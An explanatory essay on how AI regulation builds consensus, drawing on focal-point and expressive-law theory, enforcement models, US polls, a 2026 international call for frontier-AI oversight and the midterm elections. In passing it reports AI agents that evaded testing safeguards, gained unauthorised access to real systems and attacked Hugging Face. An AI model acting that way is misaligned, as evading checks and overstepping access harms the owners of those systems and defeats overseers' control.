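Scientists, companies, voters and governments could each agree to limits on AI, and each group's agreement helps in a different way. Scientists can tell legislators which dangers are serious. Companies that accept a rule have less reason to lobby against it, voters can reward politicians for passing it, and only governments can sign a treaty. One group may agree long before another. It is also easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to agree on a compute threshold or on who should inspect whose data centres.

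### How a rule can work without a penalty

If people mainly want to do what others are doing, a government can change their behaviour just by announcing a rule. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, gives the example of drivers with no custom about which side of the road to use. Once the government announces "Drive on the right", each driver expects the others to do so and has good reason to join them. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

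Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to spend six months testing a new model. If both test, customers trust their products and each company earns 10. A company that tests alone loses customers to its faster rival.

| What the company does | It earns, if its rival tests | It earns, if its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10 | 2 |
| Skips the tests | 7 | 5 |

A company that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of testing expects to earn 5.2 by testing and 5.8 by skipping the tests, so it skips them. If a new law raises that estimate to 60%, the company expects 6.8 from testing and 6.2 from skipping, so it tests, even though nobody has been fined. Roussel and colleagues include a similar situation between states, which they call Trust, in their model.

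The result changes if a company can earn 12, instead of 7, by skipping tests that its rival runs. Skipping is then better whatever the rival does, so an announcement achieves nothing. An expected fine of more than 3 would make testing better whatever the rival does. A fine of 2.5 would be enough only if the company thought its rival was more likely than not to test. Smaller penalties can therefore work when companies expect each other to obey.

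McAdams says that focal points do not replace penalties. An unusually fierce fighter may gain from a fight that most people would avoid, and only punishment will stop him. Much the same is true of a malicious developer. McAdams also discusses pilots, who might refuse to rely on an unenforced traffic rule because one pilot's mistake could kill them. Governments could have the same difficulty with a pause on superintelligence, because an announcement will not reassure a state that fears losing everything if it pauses alone.

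*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a game where each wanted the other to give way but both would suffer if neither did. A message that highlighted one outcome tended to produce that outcome, even when a random mechanical process had chosen the message. This is good evidence that focal points can settle a conflict, though we can infer little from it about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

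The New Rambler's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's work, adds that stop signs work much better in some countries than in others. In an Indian town the reviewer visited, most drivers seemed to treat the signs as suggestions. A rule is a focal point only if people expect others to follow it, and they learn what to expect partly from how earlier rules fared.

### What people learn from a law

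Legislators can also use a law to express disapproval. Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that doing so can change what people consider normal. One of his examples was a law requiring people to clean up after their dogs. The police rarely enforce such laws, but people may feel ashamed to break them.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a law, though. According to *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025), a government that knows most people already behave well can show its confidence by choosing mild penalties, while one that knows some behaviour is more harmful than people realise can convey the danger with harsh penalties. A harsh AI law might convince companies that the risk is serious, or that their competitors are cheating.

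Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele that shows the second problem. Pairs of players did best if both worked hard. When a third person who had watched an earlier round introduced penalties, the players who had been working hard took this as a sign that their partners had not, and put in less effort themselves. A government that introduces strict AI rules would therefore do well to publish its evidence of danger, so that companies don't have to guess its reasons.

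Mild rules can work if the people bound by them helped to choose them. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, penalties too small to deter selfish players had no effect when the experimenters imposed them. When players voted for the same penalties, they contributed significantly more to a common fund, largely because the vote led them to expect each other to contribute more. This favours negotiating AI rules with the companies and states that must follow them, but companies can use the negotiations to weaken the rules, as they did when New York's RAISE Act lost its outside evaluations.

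### When people stop respecting a rule

In 1626, Louis XIII of France banned duelling. French officers still fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, killing more than 4,000 people. The authorities saw few duels and relied on reports from witnesses, who mostly belonged to the same circles as the duellists and accepted the practice. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) uses this case to introduce a model of laws that conflict with custom.

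In the model, each person deals with one randomly chosen partner. If officials miss a violation, the partner may report it, but only if the partner obeys the law too. Suppose officials notice 10% of violations unaided, and law-abiding partners report every violation that officials miss. If 90% of companies obey, violators face a 91% chance of punishment. If only 30% obey, the chance falls to 37%. With a fine of $100 million, a violation worth $50 million would lose money on average when 90% of companies obey but make money when 30% do, even though the law and the officials are the same.

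A strict law can therefore fail by turning too many people into violators at once. Acemoglu and Jackson find that a sudden, severe law may backfire, while a government that tightens the law gradually can change customs as it does so. In their model, higher fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain behave worse, partly because they adapt to each other. This is another perverse incentive, and it could matter if the remaining violators were the most dangerous AI developers.

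An overly broad law can also protect offenders it was not aimed at, because people who are breaking one law hesitate to report violations of another. If Hawaii's bill had passed, a small firm that had never filed proof of safety for its recommendation program might have hesitated to report a client's attempt to build a cyberweapon.

Reporting works less well when violators deal mainly with each other. Most of a frontier company's employees, suppliers and customers obey the law, whereas someone who shares modified open-weight models in a private online group may never meet anyone willing to report it. So if people lost respect for the rules, enforcement would suffer most against reckless companies, because it relies more on the cooperation of people around them.

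Gradual tightening may be too slow for AI. The customs that Acemoglu and Jackson describe change from one generation of people to the next, while AI developers may produce several generations of models in a year or two.

### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Campaigners who want an international ban on superintelligence disagree about how much effort to spend on weaker laws. Those who favour working on them argue that governments can't enforce a ban until they know who has the chips and skills to build advanced AI, and that disclosure laws start to provide this information. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers could also reveal a frightening failure early enough for governments to respond. Even a modest law creates an office, some trained staff and a few legal definitions that governments can use for the next law.

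Opponents of these rules worry that a weak law would delay a ban, because politicians could say they had dealt with the problem and campaigners who spent two years on the law could have spent that time on the ban. Drafting a disclosure law may take a great deal of an organisation's time away from other work, but publishing a short statement of support takes almost none. A law that holds companies to their own safety promises may also lead them to promise less.

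The evidence from psychology is inconclusive. Salespeople sometimes use the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for something small first in the hope that the customer will then agree to something larger. In a 1983 review of experiments on the technique, Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, with some effects in the opposite direction. It would be a stretch to apply even a clear result to legislatures.

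The American state laws are more direct evidence. New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, which seems to have served as a focal point for legislators. But SB 53's influence weakened New York's bill, whereas people usually expect a stepping stone to lead to stronger rules. Illinois later went further than SB 53, however, by requiring outside evaluators, and California's governor now wants to strengthen the state's own law.

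A weak rule is a good first step only if legislators can strengthen it later. The federal framework that the White House has proposed could make that harder because it would override state laws. If Congress passed a weak version, states could no longer build on their own laws, and companies would have a strong reason to defend the federal one.

### What the American public wants

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*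 (2025).

The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A politician who privately favours a ban may be more willing to support it in public after seeing that others do. In this respect the statement works like McAdams's focal points, although it is not a law.

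The signatories have agreed to less than it might seem. The statement's two conditions do not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. The statement also defines superintelligence much more narrowly than Sanders and Casar's summary of their ban bill does, so someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill.

Polls show wide support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, preferably similar to that for medicines. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with the statement's position against building superintelligence for now and 5% supported the status quo.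 The institute campaigns for this position, and few people would tell a pollster that a company should build something before it is safe, but it is hard to explain such a large margin by wording alone.

The same poll found that what people expected differed from what they wanted. Half of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's full analysis. Seeing companies obey a rule might therefore change people's expectations more than their opinions.

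University surveys have found less dramatic but compatible results. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI and that the issue was not polarised. A national poll published in March by Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI.

A University of Maryland survey comes closer to testing whether people still support a ban after hearing arguments against it. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Afterwards, 74% were in favour, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support had fallen from 81% in 2024, and a ban on weapons that kill without human control is easier to support than a ban on superintelligence,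 which might also cure diseases. Still, the result suggests that many people will support a treaty after hearing the case against it.

The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties differ on regulation despite their equal concern. It also found that 47% of adults had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 44% had some or a lot. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes another national poll, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which majorities across party lines said the government had done too little. Many Americans seem to want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so effectively.

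### World leaders and American voters

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal for stronger oversight of AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

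By 25 September, 26 countries had joined the call, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). But neither the United States nor China had signed, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) therefore questioned whether the initiative could lead to global rules. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the call, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

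The countries that signed could still have some effect. A company that wants to sell in Germany, Canada and Singapore might prefer one set of tests to three. If those governments agreed on a standard, it could become a focal point without American help, but so far they have only promised to work towards one. The call contains no pause or ban, and Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded that every country should also introduce licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. More countries may have signed because the call didn't include such strong measures.

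In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, chatbots for children and the electricity bills that many voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and it considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

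The Future of Life Institute titled its statement on the Senate results "The pro-human movement is winning". That goes too far if it means voters chose a ban on superintelligence, since someone angry about an electricity bill may have no view on loss of control. A new federal law would also need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and so a good number of Republican votes. Bannon's signature on the statement shows that some of Trump's allies might support strict rules. If voters start to see those rules as a Democratic cause, that support will be harder to turn into Republican votes.

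### Did rules or accidents bring people together?

The autumn 2025 polls were conducted before SB 53 took effect, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. So neither enforcement of frontier AI laws nor the accidents of 2026 can explain why most Americans already wanted regulation. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers reported similar patterns in 2022, which suggests that at least some of these attitudes are older than the current dispute.

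The agreement among companies and governments came later, and its causes are easier to see. The leaders' call refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the same attack and faster progress through recursive self-improvement. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after the attack. None of them said a precautionary law had persuaded them.

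Laws may have had more influence on what people proposed once they were alarmed. The EU's AI Act already included serious-incident reports and testing of advanced models, and the leaders asked for versions of both. But companies had used similar ideas in their own frameworks, so the law was not the only possible source. The most likely explanation is that accidents and new capabilities created most of the will to act in 2026, and that existing rules supplied some of the proposals' wording.

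Early rules are still useful because a government that has to write a law in the month after an accident will probably use whatever draft is available. If that draft is a careful testing law, the result may be much better than a hurried ban.

### Did calls for delay turn researchers against safety?

Kokotajlo's old objection to calls for postponement was that they would set AI researchers against people working on safety. A commenter on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* went further, predicting that researchers would see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Another argued that safety researchers would share the blame for the campaign if they advised it, but that legislators would write worse rules without their help. The post's author suggested leaving the campaign to a separate group, and Kokotajlo said that research into how people in the field would respond could change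 his mind.

Recent events count against the strong version of the prediction. Hinton, one of the most respected AI researchers, signed a call for prohibition. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a framework for slowing risky jumps in capability, and in September the leaders of four companies endorsed slower development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

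Hubinger's job is safety, so his alarm is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Famous signatories and chief executives are also easier to notice than engineers who quietly resent the campaign. A survey that followed ordinary researchers over several years would be better evidence. Still, years of calls for delay did not stop leading researchers and companies from supporting some forms of it.

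The commenter who feared a backlash also proposed persuading researchers first and seeking laws afterwards, but wondered whether laws would still be needed by then. Events in 2026 suggest they would be. Several company leaders now say they want to go more slowly, but each still has a reason to keep up with the others.

### When agreement is worth the cost

The benefit of consensus has to outweigh any harm from hiding, rushing and other responses to perverse incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 5%. A new rule leads a few reckless companies to hide their work, which raises the chance to 5.1%. An effective international agreement would later cut the risk by 2 percentage points. To offset the added risk, the rule has to make that agreement 5 percentage points more likely, because 5% of 2 points is 0.1.

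| Effect of the rule on the chance of an effective agreement | Change in risk through the agreement | Change in risk through secrecy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points more likely | −0.2 points | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| 5 points more likely | −0.1 points | +0.1 points | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| 5 points less likely | +0.1 points | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |

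If the agreement had a 50% chance of coming before the danger, the rule would have to make the agreement 10 percentage points more likely. The calculation also leaves out the rule's ordinary drawbacks, such as delayed medicines and compliance spending.

A disclosure law does well by this measure. It gives companies little reason to hide, so even a small contribution to later agreement may justify it. The same is true of a common testing standard among companies that would each test if they expected the others to. Malicious developers will ignore both rules, but neither makes them more dangerous, and companies can benefit from a common standard without everyone following it.

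The consensus argument is much weaker for a strict ban in one country. If the ban moved work into secret or less careful laboratories and so raised the risk by half a percentage point, it would have to make the international agreement 25 points more likely to offset that. One country's ban might impress other governments, but the hostile reception of Amodei's proposals in Beijing shows how easily a rival can see restraint as a trick. Supporters would need a better reason for the ban, such as good evidence that the ban itself would stop most of the dangerous work.

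Open violations also affect whether a testing law is worth its costs. A heavy fine shows other companies that the law is enforced, but if a company openly breaks the law and keeps both its profits and its customers, competitors that were testing only because they expected everyone to test may stop. A legislature that cannot pay for inspectors would often do better to pass a narrower law that it can enforce.

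Agreement among most states helps a treaty on superintelligence if it isolates the other states, cuts off their chips or gives them reason to fear being caught. Agreement alone is not enough, because if 190 governments kept the treaty and one secretly built a system that nobody could control, the 190 would still suffer the catastrophe.
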